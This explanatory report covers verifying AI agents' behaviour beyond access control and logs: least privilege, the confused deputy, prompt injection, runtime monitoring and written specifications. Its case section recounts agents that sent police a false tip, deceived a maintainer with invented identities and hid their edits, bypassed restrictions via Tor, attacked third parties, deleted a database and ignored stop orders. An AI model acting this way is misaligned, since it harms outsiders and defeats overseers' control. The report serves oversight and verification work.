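# Verifying that autonomous AI agents behave correctly, beyond access control and activity logs

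## What hardening, access control and logging can and cannot show

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model, usually a large language model, that chooses and carries out actions through software tools with little human intervention. Unlike a chatbot that only explains how to get a refund, an agent can issue one. An agent acts through tool calls, each of which is one request to a program or service, such as reading a customer's record or sending a payment. The model reads the service's reply and picks the next call, repeating this until the task ends. The trace is the ordered list of actions and responses in one run. The transcript is the full text of the run, including the instructions, the model's messages and any reasoning that the system recorded.

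Verifying an agent means establishing from evidence that it is behaving correctly. Organisations that deploy agents inherit configuration hardening, access control and activity logging from ordinary computer security. All three are useful, but they don't by themselves show that the agent is behaving correctly.

### Three controls and their questions

Configuration hardening means setting up a system so that it exposes few weaknesses, for example by isolating programs from one another, choosing safe defaults and removing unneeded functions. According to MITRE's *Harden*, an entry in a catalogue of cyber defences, this work generally happens before a system goes online. The US standards institute NIST defines hardening more narrowly as patching vulnerabilities and "turning off nonessential services", a definition quoted in the glossary of the open-source security foundation OpenSSF (2025).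 Hardening starts from a description of the system, including its software, settings and known flaws, and produces a safer configuration. From it, an operator learns whether the system around the agent is configured safely.

Access control is the set of rules that determine whether a given identity may perform a given operation on a given resource. *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) describes an access control framework for agents that intercepts each call and works out, with the application's help, which permissions the call needs. The framework then subtracts whatever the user's grants cover, and the call goes ahead if nothing remains. For example, an agent that wants to create a calendar event on 15 October 2026 needs the "create" permission for that day, which a "create" grant for the whole of October covers.

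*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) uses "permission" for a unit of policy that allows a specific operation, and "approval" for a person's explicit confirmation that lets a sensitive operation proceed. Both determine whether a given identity may perform a given operation.

An activity log records the time, identity and operation for each event the logging software could detect, and perhaps the result. An investigator can learn from it what happened in those events, but not whether any of it was right.

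That leaves a fourth question. Is what the agent is doing now what it should be doing?

### Permitted actions and correct actions

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles complaints. The agent may read orders, and it may issue refunds of up to 200 dollars each. A customer writes that a 180-dollar lamp arrived broken. The agent reads the order, finds that the complaint qualifies and asks the payment service for a refund of 180 dollars. The service pays, but its reply gets lost on the way back. Having no confirmation, the agent sends the request again, and the customer receives 360 dollars for a 180-dollar lamp. (Zhou and Zhang list this hazard among the difficulties of authorising agents: a retry can repeat an operation whose outcome is unknown.)

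The shop had hardened its server, the agent's credentials were valid, and both refunds were under the limit. The log was complete, with two entries for the same order a few seconds apart. The second refund was wrong because the shop should refund an order's price only once. Someone reading the log might well notice the error, but only if they knew that rule, which is not in the log.

Let P be the set of actions that the current technical controls allow, whether or not anyone wanted them, and let C be the set of actions that are correct in the situation. The first refund is in both sets, while the second is only in P. Some correct actions are outside P. For example, if a customer is owed 250 dollars, paying it is correct, but the agent cannot do so and has to pass the case to a person. Access control, when it works, keeps the agent inside P, so the errors it lets through are the actions in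 P that are outside C.

The standard way to shrink that region is least privilege. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) that every program and every user should operate with the smallest set of privileges the job requires. An agent with no access to the payroll, for example, cannot make payroll errors. But the shop cannot narrow P until it matches C. Lowering the limit from 200 dollars to 180 still allows the double refund, while lowering it to 100 blocks both the second refund and the first, which the customer was owed.

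A conventional check uses only the identity, the operation, the resource and perhaps a few details such as the amount. In the shop's case, all of these are the same for both refunds. However carefully it is written, a rule based only on this information must treat both calls the same way, so it either allows the wrong refund or blocks the right one.

In the refund case, the missing information is the order of the calls, one of which came after the other had succeeded. Purpose can also matter. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), gives the example of an agent that could use its permission to read email to summarise meeting notes or to extract password reset links. Circumstances matter too. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent with a report queued for delivery. If the recipient's contact details change or someone withdraws the approval, the report is no longer fine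 to send, even though it was when the agent prepared it.

The rule could take more information into account. The payment service could refuse any second refund on the same order, and Zhou and Zhang survey several systems that keep a history of the session and reject prohibited combinations of actions. The shop should have such a rule, but someone first has to write down that an order gets only one refund. That sentence is a small specification, meaning a statement of correct behaviour precise enough to judge an action or a run against, and enforcing it is already a form of verification, whatever the product is called. The rule also catches only the error its author thought of, so the payment service would still refund a customer whose lamp was never broken.

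Sharma and Grossman acknowledge this limit in their own system, which "cannot ensure that the *correct* action is performed". In one of their examples, a user asks an agent to find room on a calendar for a meeting, and the agent makes room by deleting existing events. If the user has granted permission to modify the calendar, the deletion passes the check.

How often agents overstep in this way depends heavily on the task. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) reports a benchmark in which agents went beyond what the user had authorised in 19.2% of 6,864 runs. Completing a task did not mean the agent had stayed within its authorisation. GLM 5.3 completed almost every task, but overstepped while doing so in up to 24.8% of its runs. Running the models at high rather than low effort made no significant difference. Many of the tasks deliberately pressure agents to overstep, for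 example through a planted malicious instruction, so the 19.2% figure is not an estimate for everyday use.

The set P exists as a configuration file, but often nobody has written down C. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) examines checkers, often language models, that decide whether the user has authorised a coding agent's next action. Users typically describe a goal without listing which actions they permit or prohibit, so a checker can go wrong just because it lacks that information.

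### The confused deputy

The lamp example involved no attacker. An agent can also take a permitted but wrong action when someone who lacks a privilege exploits the agent's. Security engineers call this the confused deputy problem, after Norm Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a "nearly true story" about a computer-sharing company. Users there could run a compiler (a program that translates code) and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler could also write files in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics and the company kept its billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the billing records. The operating system allowed the write because it checked the compiler's permissions, and the compiler was authorized to write there.

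Hardy's diagnosis was that the compiler "serves two masters". It had some authority from the user and some from the company, but no way to specify which to use for a given file. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) applies the definition to agents whose model uses a legitimate capability for a person or purpose that nobody intended.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* describes two scenarios of this kind. The directorate issued the guidance in May 2026 with two American agencies and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. In one scenario, an organisation gives an agent broad write access across the file system so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a security patch on all devices and also to clean up the firewall logs, and the agent does both. The deletion passes the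 access check because the agent's permissions cover it, even though the request comes from someone outside the privileged IT group. The agencies file this case under behaviour risks and do not call it a confused deputy, but it has the structure Hardy described.

In the other scenario, which the agencies do label a confused deputy, an organisation lets an agent manage procurement approvals and dealings with vendors. To reduce friction, it gives the agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only once, at deployment. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's outputs. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, and alters contracts and approves payments without setting off an alert. Because every action runs under a trusted identity, the audit logs appear legitimate and the organisation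 takes longer to notice. The log is accurate, since the agent's account did approve those payments, and someone checking it for an unknown user or a refused request would find neither.

Hardy's fix for the compiler was to give it a separate token for each file that both names the file and authorises writing to it, so that the compiler could no longer use its own rights to write a user's output over the billing records. This kind of fix is hard to apply to language models. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, calls them "inherently confusable" deputies. A model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stretch of text, with no enforced boundary between them, so a sentence in a customer's email can act as a command, which is known as prompt injection. David C argues that developers can make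 such attacks rarer and less harmful but may never rule them out, and would put most of the effort into fixed, non-AI limits on what the system can do.

### Permissions that stand still

The procurement agent's permissions were set on its first day. Shi and colleagues argue from cases like this that an agent can become less trustworthy during a run while its permissions stay the same. Conventional systems check an identity once and give it fixed privileges, assuming that the program behind it will keep behaving as its code dictates, but an agent's behaviour depends on what it has just read.

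They support this with a proof. For any computer program and input, it is possible to build an agent whose instructions are to simulate the program on that input and delete the root directory if, and only if, the program halts. No verifier can always tell safe agents from unsafe ones in advance, because it could then also tell whether any program halts, which is known to be impossible.

The proof is sound, and it rules out a method that judges every conceivable agent, on every input, before the agent runs. Shi and colleagues draw a broader conclusion from it, that static access control is "structurally incapable" of governing agents. But a system can still refuse a particular deletion when the request arrives, and an auditor can still judge a finished trace. If anything, the result is a reason to check agents while they run.

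Their remedy is to let permission vary with trust. They define a safety margin ratio

SMR = (T_B × T_I) / R

where T_B is the trust that the agent's current picture of the world deserves, T_I the trust that its plan deserves, and R the destructive potential of the action. Above a high threshold the action goes ahead, between a high and a low threshold a person decides, and below the low one the system refuses. With invented numbers, say the refund agent has 0.9 for each kind of trust, a refund has a risk of 0.6, and the thresholds are 2 and 1. The ratio is 0.81 / 0.6, or 1.35, and the refund goes to a person. If the agent has just read a suspicious attachment and T_B drops to 0.5, the ratio falls to 0.75 and the system refuses.

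This would plausibly have helped with the procurement agent, but it helps less with the lamp refunds. The refund agent read nothing suspicious, so the second refund scores the same 1.35 as the first unless someone counts a missing confirmation as grounds for doubt. The formula also needs trust values as inputs, and working out how far an agent deserves trust at a given moment is much the same problem as working out whether it is behaving correctly.

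Static permissions can also go out of date, which is a simpler problem to fix. The six agencies warn that a system that evaluates entitlements only at start-up can keep acting on a stale "allow" decision, and they recommend checking identity and authorisation again for each request. Saltzer and Schroeder made the same recommendation in 1975, writing that systems need to check every access to every object and that designers should be suspicious of remembered results. Fresh checks keep P up to date but do not bring it closer to C.

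### What the six agencies recommend

Beyond access control, the agencies advise operators to monitor an agent's internal processes as well as its inputs and outputs, and to look for unusual patterns using rules or behavioural baselines (statistical descriptions of the agent's usual behaviour). They recommend alerts when an agent's stated intentions differ from its actions, a check of its active objectives against an approved baseline specification before it acts, and several independent monitoring systems that compare the agent's own reports with the system logs. The agencies consider outputs especially valuable because they are among the "few concrete data points available for monitoring behaviour", and recommend confirming the critical parts against more than one source. For the refund agent, that could mean comparing its report of a refund with the payment service's ledger.

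Under this advice, system designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need human approval. A person should also review any request to delete logs before it is carried out, a requirement that would have stopped the update agent.

The agencies write that existing methods for evaluating the security of agents can be sensitive to minor changes of wording, vary from one scenario to the next and capture real conditions only in part. They say the resulting gaps make "reliable validation of agent security and system architectures nearly impossible". This statement covers only security, but a test of whether the shop's agent pays the right refunds could have the same three weaknesses. For now, the agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and assuming that they may behave unexpectedly.

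### Working as intended is its own question

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), also known as NIST AI 800-4, makes a similar division. It sorts monitoring into six categories, each with its own question. The categories are based on three workshops that NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held in 2025 and its review of 87 papers on how organisations monitor AI systems after release. The last column applies the categories to the double refund.

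| Category | Question | The double refund |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | No |
| Operational | Does the system maintain consistent service across its infrastructure? | Mostly; one reply went missing |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to humans and high quality? | Depends on what the agent told the customer and the staff |
| Security | Is the system secure against attacks and misuse? | Nobody attacked or misused it |
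| Compliance | Does the system adhere to relevant regulations and directives? | Yes, unless some rule covers duplicate payments |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Hardly at issue |

A shop that monitored only security and compliance could find nothing wrong. Rao and colleagues note that the categories overlap. As the compliance row shows, a duplicate payment counts under two headings once a company adopts a written rule against it. But an agent can also fail to work as intended in ways that no regulation or directive mentions, and those failures are not compliance matters.

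Functionality is also hard to monitor, for reasons that have little to do with security. The workshop participants complained that they lacked "ground truth", a reliable set of right answers to compare outputs with. For example, the shop can look up which refunds it paid, but not which ones its customers deserved. Participants also asked how to set a baseline for performance and how large a deviation should trigger a review. Rao and colleagues observe that people seem fairly clear about what to monitor for functionality and are looking for methods, but are still working out what to look for when monitoring compliance.

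### What the controls contribute

The three controls are still necessary. Least privilege, in Saltzer and Schroeder's words, "limits the damage that can result from an accident or error", even when nobody foresaw the error. The refund agent's limit did not prevent the second payment, but it capped the loss from any single mistake at 200 dollars. Least privilege also helps with verification, because fewer programs hold each privilege and so there are fewer to examine when something goes wrong with it. Sharma and Grossman call access control "necessary but insufficient" and treat it as a prerequisite for dealing with agents' other security problems.

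In the same 1975 paper, Saltzer and Schroeder warned that concentrating narrowly on protection mechanisms "may lead to false confidence in the system as a whole", especially when those mechanisms are logically impossible to defeat. Jin and colleagues avoid encouraging such confidence in Agentao, a runtime (the software layer in which an agent operates) that combines permissions, isolation and traces that an investigator can replay. They present it as a way to make agents easier to govern and inspect, and state that it provides no formal safety guarantees.

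Any judgement about an agent's behaviour also depends directly on these controls. Without reliable identities, nobody can tell which agent made a call. If an agent can bypass the service that records its calls, the trace is incomplete. An agent with write access to its own logs can remove evidence that a later check would need, as the update agent did with the firewall's logs. This is why the agencies recommend isolating agents where they cannot write to any logs.

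## Cases in which agents acted within their permissions and still acted wrongly

The double refund is invented, but in 2026 several organisations and users reported real agents that did the wrong thing with access they already had. Readers can compare the cases by what the agent was able and told to do, what it did, what record existed, and how and when anyone noticed. One agent did something its instructions had failed to rule out. Others acted against outsiders while pursuing a task, took a destructive step nobody had asked for, or kept going after the user ordered a stop.

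### A false tip about a homicide

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide during an automated test run by its developer, Anthropic. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 October in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes several kinds of unwanted behaviour, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites.

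The model's task was to make up example tasks for randomly selected webpages and then carry them out. Its instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive. They did not prohibit submitting forms, according to Anthropic's report, quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The model had live internet access, and one of the pages it reached was PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which has a form for the public to send in information about unsolved killings. The model needed no password or stolen credential to use the form.

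The model wrote that it might have information about the case and recalled seeing "someone matching the description" near the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes Anthropic's report at length, adds that the website gave no description of a perpetrator and that the model left the name and contact fields empty. The tip therefore referred to a description that did not exist and asked for a reply that the police had no way to send. Anyone comparing the form with the page could have spotted both problems without knowing anything about the killing.

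Anthropic and the Philadelphia police each had a record of the tip, but the police found theirs in the website's tip records only after Anthropic had told them about it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), a report by the Associated Press. The police copy was marked as spam, and the website had never forwarded it to investigators. Officials did not explain why the tip went to spam, so the filter may have stopped it for a reason unrelated to its being false.

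Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The police department says the company contacted it on 7 October, while a note in Anthropic's report gives 8 October. The department called the delay "unacceptable". One likely reason appears in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, before the company knew of the tip. Anthropic had been monitoring some high-risk evaluations, a few in real time, but for most it ran automated reviews on only a sample of the transcripts afterwards. A transcript outside the sample could go unreviewed for months.

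It would be easy to blame the missing line about forms.

A longer list would have covered this case, but a ban on every form would also have blocked many ordinary search boxes. The model's error was in the content of the form. A suitable rule would be something like "tell real people and organisations nothing false", but an access check cannot apply that rule because it can detect that a program is sending a form, not whether the statement in it is true.

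The online shop's refund agent could also act wrongly without breaking a rule. Suppose the shop tells it never to exceed the refund limit, alter an order or share a customer's details. To recover the cost of the broken lamp, the agent fills in the courier's online claim form and states that the box arrived crushed, though nobody had told it so. The claim breaks none of the three rules, and the log records only that the agent sent a form to a company the shop deals with every day.

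Anthropic wrote that the model seemed to have been "producing example content for the task" and not trying to mislead anyone. That explanation may well be right, and it matters for deciding how to train the next model. But the action was still wrong, because the police received the same false statement either way. Better instructions would not necessarily prevent every such error. In a separate incident, reported in an Associated Press story in Fortune, a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping before submission.

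After finding the tip, Anthropic shut down the automated test and added a validation step for future ones, according to the police statement reported in The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026). It also cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably detects such behaviour. Cutting off access blocks right actions as well as wrong ones, as does lowering the shop's refund limit to 100 dollars. Bot Mutiny notes that the company has also built tools that blocked every case in its report when it tested them, though it already knew about those cases.

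### The UK institute's cybersecurity exercise

A week after the police tip, agents under test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, began acting against people outside the test. The main account is AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August. The test was a cybersecurity challenge in which agents had to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. AISI ran it 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs it found 19 actions that went beyond the scope of the test and reached the live internet.

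AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access so that they could download tools and so that it could measure what they could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. For the same reason, it had switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and outputs. Nobody had told the agents not to use the connection against outsiders or not to deceive people. AISI explains that these instructions had not seemed clearly necessary for models with alignment training, which is intended to make a model behave as its developers want.

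In the most serious run, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers and used several invented identities to press one of them to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also tried to persuade people, or their AI coding tools, to run harmful code, and it left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But the institute says that several cases came close to succeeding and that the outcome depended on human vigilance.

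The behaviour lasted from 25 to 28 July. On the morning of the 28th, AISI's security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get round some restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project. Staff began reading the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour of the alert they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. They then checked all the runs, using automated transcript scans and expert review.

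So the alarm was triggered by an unusual route for network traffic, not by detection of deception. An agent that had sent the same messages over an ordinary connection might have gone unnoticed for longer. AISI acknowledges that its general monitoring caught the traffic after the fact and that it had no monitoring built to watch the evaluation as it ran. The transcripts were still essential because they gave investigators a record separate from the agent's public GitHub activity, which the agent could rewrite. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the institute has since scanned around 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour it may have missed.

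Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs (3%), and the remaining five models took none in 44 runs. These percentages are a poor guide to how often either model would do this elsewhere, because the conditions were unusual and the runs were not independent. Most of the actions belonged to one sustained line of activity by a single agent, and later agents found and used the accounts and material it had left behind.

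The test's share of the blame is debatable. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it had to go outside the intended scope to solve the challenge. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards rule-breaking, but also reports that some agents behaved this way when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. It cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

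The agents mostly acted within their permissions. None broke out of its sandbox, the isolated environment in which AISI ran it, or attacked the institute's systems. But the use of Tor bypassed another organisation's control, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity broke its terms of service. The rest of the activity passed through a connection that AISI had opened for another purpose. Downloading a tool from GitHub and deceiving a maintainer there both involve traffic to the same site, so a rule based only on the address cannot separate them. A finer rule could allow downloads and block posts. AISI is now building more detailed network controls, as well as monitoring that can block an action during a run.

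### A real company with a fictional company's name

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside organisations' systems during testing. The company later found a fourth, from January, which its first scan of the transcripts had missed. In all four, an outside partner had built the test environment and mistakenly left it connected to the internet.

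The prompts falsely stated that the model had no internet access and did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real company. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that the company it had found was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise because the test network could reach it and the name matched. It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. The same mistake occurred in four runs.

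Opus 4.7 had in effect treated being able to reach a system as permission to attack it. In a later assessment, Anthropic tested whether clearer instructions would have helped by restarting the model partway through the transcript with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The model then went ahead much less often. Since these incidents, the company has asked outside testers to list the permitted targets and actions in every prompt, and to phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of as claims about the environment, which may turn out to be wrong.

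Clearer information had less effect on Claude Mythos 5, which published a malicious package in a public software repository in another of the incidents. Fifteen outside systems installed it. The model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated, and Anthropic at first took this largely at face value. When researchers reran parts of the episode with stronger signs that the internet was real, the model became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. One experiment changed authorisation and the other changed realism, so they don't directly compare the models. Still, the results make it hard to attribute all these errors to badly written prompts.

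These cases are less clearly examples of permitted actions. The models did not have to break out of their own environment, because the connection was open, but they did break into other people's systems. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended. But this ordinary security measure would not have improved the models' judgement.

### A database deleted in nine seconds

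PocketOS is a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted its production database, the live one that customers depend on. The founder, Jer Crane, published an account of what happened. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing routine work in a staging environment, a copy of the system that developers use for testing.

According to Crane, the agent encountered a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a storage volume at the company's hosting provider, Railway. It searched for a way to do so and found an access token in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and, Crane says, did not know that it also authorised destructive operations. The deletion took one request and about nine seconds. It also removed the backups stored on the same volume, although Railway later recovered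 the data.

Railway's access check worked as configured, since the token was valid and covered the operation. The agent stayed within the token's permissions and did not have to defeat any technical control, but it went beyond what its user had authorised, because nobody had given it that token for this job. Least privilege would have been enough to prevent the deletion, because a token limited to web domains could not have deleted a database.

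There was also a record, including an explanation the agent wrote when Crane asked about the deletion afterward. The agent admitted it had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A person reading the log has no time to stop an action this fast and this hard to reverse, so any useful check has to happen before the agent sends the request.

### Emails deleted after an order to stop

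Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, connected her email to OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on a user's own computer. She asked it to suggest which messages to archive or delete, and told it not to act until she approved. In February 2026, the agent began deleting messages in bulk without her approval. Yue saw this happening but could not stop it.

Yue sent the agent several messages from her phone telling it to stop. It carried on, and she had to run to the computer to shut it down. The chat held a full record of her instruction, the agent's actions and her orders to stop. Nobody needed to investigate to know that the agent was wrong in this case.

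According to Yue, the same routine had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the agent had to compress its working history, and her instruction to wait for approval was lost in the process. If so, the only safeguard against the deletions was a sentence in the model's input, because the email account would have accepted a deletion at any point. An approval step in the software, outside the model, would have survived the compression, and so would a stop button that ended the program instead of sending the model another message to interpret.

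The case also shows that a successful trial can be poor evidence of how an agent will behave under different conditions. If the shop had tested its refund agent on twenty short complaints, it would have learned little about how the agent would handle a customer with hundreds of pages of correspondence, where an early instruction such as "ask before refunding twice" might no longer be in the model's context.

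### When an agent breaks through a boundary

In OpenAI's July 2026 incident, by contrast, the isolation itself failed. On 21 July the company disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and then breached systems at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Anthropic's August post, the models had escaped by using a previously unknown vulnerability.

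Better isolation is part of the remedy for this kind of escape. Anthropic responded to the disclosure by moving its high-risk cybersecurity tests into stronger sandboxes and having its models look for ways out, so that it could fix the weaknesses they found. But a stronger sandbox would not have stopped the agents in the UK exercise, which got out using access that AISI had given them, or protected Yue's emails, which the agent was supposed to be able to reach.

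Some of the other behaviour in Anthropic's October report falls between these two types. When Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a scientific tool hosted by a university, it plainly bypassed a control by using a flaw in a script on the university's server to run commands there. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in the settings file of a local government's property map and used them to query the server behind the map directly. The server accepted the tokens, much as Railway did in the PocketOS case, although nobody had issued them for the agent's use. Anthropic describes most of these actions as "persistence", in which the model works around a restriction instead of stopping when it cannot complete a task.

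| Case | What the agent could do and what its instructions were | Record | How and when anyone noticed | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police tip, July 2026 | Open web access; no rule against submitting forms | Anthropic's records and the police website | Anthropic found it after 72 days | Gap in the instructions |
| UK exercise, July 2026 | Internet granted on purpose; no rule against targeting outsiders | Transcripts and public activity on GitHub | A traffic alert, within about three days | Action against third parties; some GitHub restrictions bypassed |
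| Opus 4.7 and the real company, disclosed July 2026 | Internet left open by mistake; no list of permitted targets | Transcripts | Anthropic's later review | Gap in the instructions and harm to a third party; the company's security breached |
| PocketOS database, April 2026 | A token with wider powers than its owner knew; a routine staging task | The agent's session and its written explanation | After the deletion, which took nine seconds | Destructive step nobody asked for |
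| Yue's emails, February 2026 | Full access to the inbox; told to wait for approval | The chat | The user, while it was happening | Stop order ignored |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 (contrast) | Sealed sandbox | Not compared here | OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July | Boundary broken |

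## Stating what correct behaviour is

Most readers already know that nobody should invent a tip about a homicide or delete a company's database, so they can see at once that the agents in these cases went wrong. An automated check needs somebody to supply such a standard, as a specification of what the agent should do. Without one, the check can report what the agent did but cannot determine whether it was correct.

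### The oracle problem

Software testers faced this difficulty long before there were AI agents. A test runs a program on some input, and the test oracle is whatever then determines whether the result is right. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines the oracle problem as the challenge of distinguishing correct from potentially incorrect behaviour for a given input. A tester can work out in advance what a sorting program should return, but nobody has the right answer for a program that simulates the climate of the next century. Without an automated oracle, a person has to judge each result.

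Agents make the problem worse because the same request can lead to many acceptable results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes their correctness as "distributional rather than point-valued". The refund agent can word an apology in many ways, and it may read the order before or after the courier's record. A test that compares each run with one stored example would reject most good runs, while a looser test might accept the double refund. As *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) points out, a wrong oracle can reject valid behaviour or overlook a defect, so testers have to test the oracle as well.

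Deriving the standard from what the system already does can build the system's errors into the standard. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites evidence that test oracles written by language models tend to capture a program's actual behaviour instead of its intended behaviour. If the program is faulty, a test with that flaw still passes. If the shop had a model write tests from last month's refund records, which include the double payment for the lamp, the tests might treat two payments as normal.

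### Where the standard comes from

*LLM-Based Test Oracles* (2026), a literature review, classifies oracles by the source of their authority, which it treats separately from their form and from the mechanism that computes a pass or fail. For an agent that handles other people's money, there are at least four such sources.

Correct behaviour depends most obviously on what the user requests. The refund agent's user is a customer who wants a refund for a lamp. The operator, here the shop, has a policy on which refunds it pays. The law and the interests of third parties limit both the request and the policy. Consumer law may entitle the customer to more than the shop offers, and a courier who did nothing wrong should not have to pay for the lamp. Correct behaviour also depends on facts, such as whether the lamp was broken when it arrived. Claude's false police tip exploited a gap in the operator's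 instructions, but the facts and the interests of the police were enough to make it wrong.

These sources can conflict. Suppose the law where a customer lives requires a refund once the customer can prove they posted the lamp, but the shop's policy is to give one only when the parcel reaches its warehouse. An agent that follows the shop's policy would break the law.

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) tested a system that compiles written policies into checks on an agent's tool calls, and found a case where the policy conflicted with the customer's request. Their policy for a simulated bank let the agent pay only recipients whom the customer had named or who appeared in the account's history. When a customer asked the agent to pay a bill stored in a file, the check refused the payment because the account number appeared only in that file. The policy was also too loose in places. In 8 of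 288 runs in which an attacker had planted instructions, the agent sent money that the customer had not asked it to send, and the check allowed it because the recipient was already in the history.

An operator therefore has to decide in advance which source prevails. The shop could reasonably put the law above its own policy, and its policy above a customer's request. Facts fall outside that ranking because they determine whether a rule applies.

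### Four rules for the refund agent

Suppose the shop now requires customers to send an item back before they get their money, and writes four rules for its agent:

1. Refund only after the return is confirmed.
2. Refund an order at most once.
3. Never refund more than was paid.
4. Refund every confirmed return within five days.

A program could not apply these rules yet because they are still ambiguous. "Confirmed" might mean that the courier scanned the parcel or that the warehouse opened it. The shop chooses the warehouse's record. Rule 3 might apply to each payment or to the total for an order. The shop chooses the total, because the duplicate refund for the lamp would otherwise satisfy the rule, since neither payment exceeded 180 dollars. Rule 2 is still worth having, because two mistaken payments of 90 dollars would not exceed 180 dollars together.

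Rules 2 and 4 can also contradict each other. If a customer orders a lamp and a rug together and returns them a week apart, there are two confirmed returns. Rule 4 requires a refund for each, but rule 2 forbids the second refund. The shop could count refunds by item, or it could put only one item in each order. We assume that it puts only one item in each order.

Rule 4 also covers refunds above the agent's 200-dollar limit, so the agent has to pass those cases on early enough for a person to pay within the five days.

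### Rules that forbid and rules that require

Rules 1 to 3 forbid something bad, and computer scientists call such rules safety properties. Rule 4 requires something good, and without its deadline it would be a liveness property. A finite trace can show a violation of a safety property but not of a liveness property, because the required event could still happen later.

A rule about an agent's complete runs, which may be endless, is a safety property if every run that violates it has a finite opening after which the run can no longer satisfy the rule, however it continues. The rule is a liveness property if every finite opening can be continued into a complete run that satisfies it.

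Once a trace contains two refunds for the same order, it has permanently violated rule 2, because nothing the agent does later can remove a refund from the trace. Without its deadline, rule 4 becomes "refund every confirmed return", which no finite trace can violate. If the warehouse confirms a return in March and the agent has paid nothing by December, the agent could still pay in January, and the complete run would then satisfy the rule. The same is true however long the trace gets.

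The five-day limit, however, makes rule 4 a safety property in the technical sense, even though the rule requires an action. If five days pass after the confirmation without a refund, no later payment can correct the violation.

The wording of a deadline also determines whether a monitor can catch actions that never happen. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou et al., 2026) formalises the rules for a simulated military agent that arranges medical evacuations. One rule allows an hour for evacuating urgent casualties, and its formula requires any launch for an urgent casualty to follow a casualty report from within the past hour. A late launch violates this formula, but failing to launch at all does not. The shop would make the same mistake if it wrote rule 4 as "no refund more than five days after confirmation", which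 catches late refunds but misses customers who never receive one. To catch missing refunds, a monitor needs a timer that goes off after five days, because an idle agent produces no events.

Kekatos and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot express an open-ended duty, such as getting a casualty to a surgical facility.

Rule 4 is also harder to enforce, because a program that checks each call can refuse a bad payment but cannot make a payment the agent has missed. An agent that does nothing obeys rules 1 to 3.

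### From written policy to checkable rules

Once the shop has settled what its rules mean, someone has to put them in a form that a program can apply. One such form is past-time temporal logic, which describes what must already have happened when an event occurs. For a single order, rule 1 becomes

H(refund → O confirmed)

where H means "at every point so far" and O means "now or at some earlier point".

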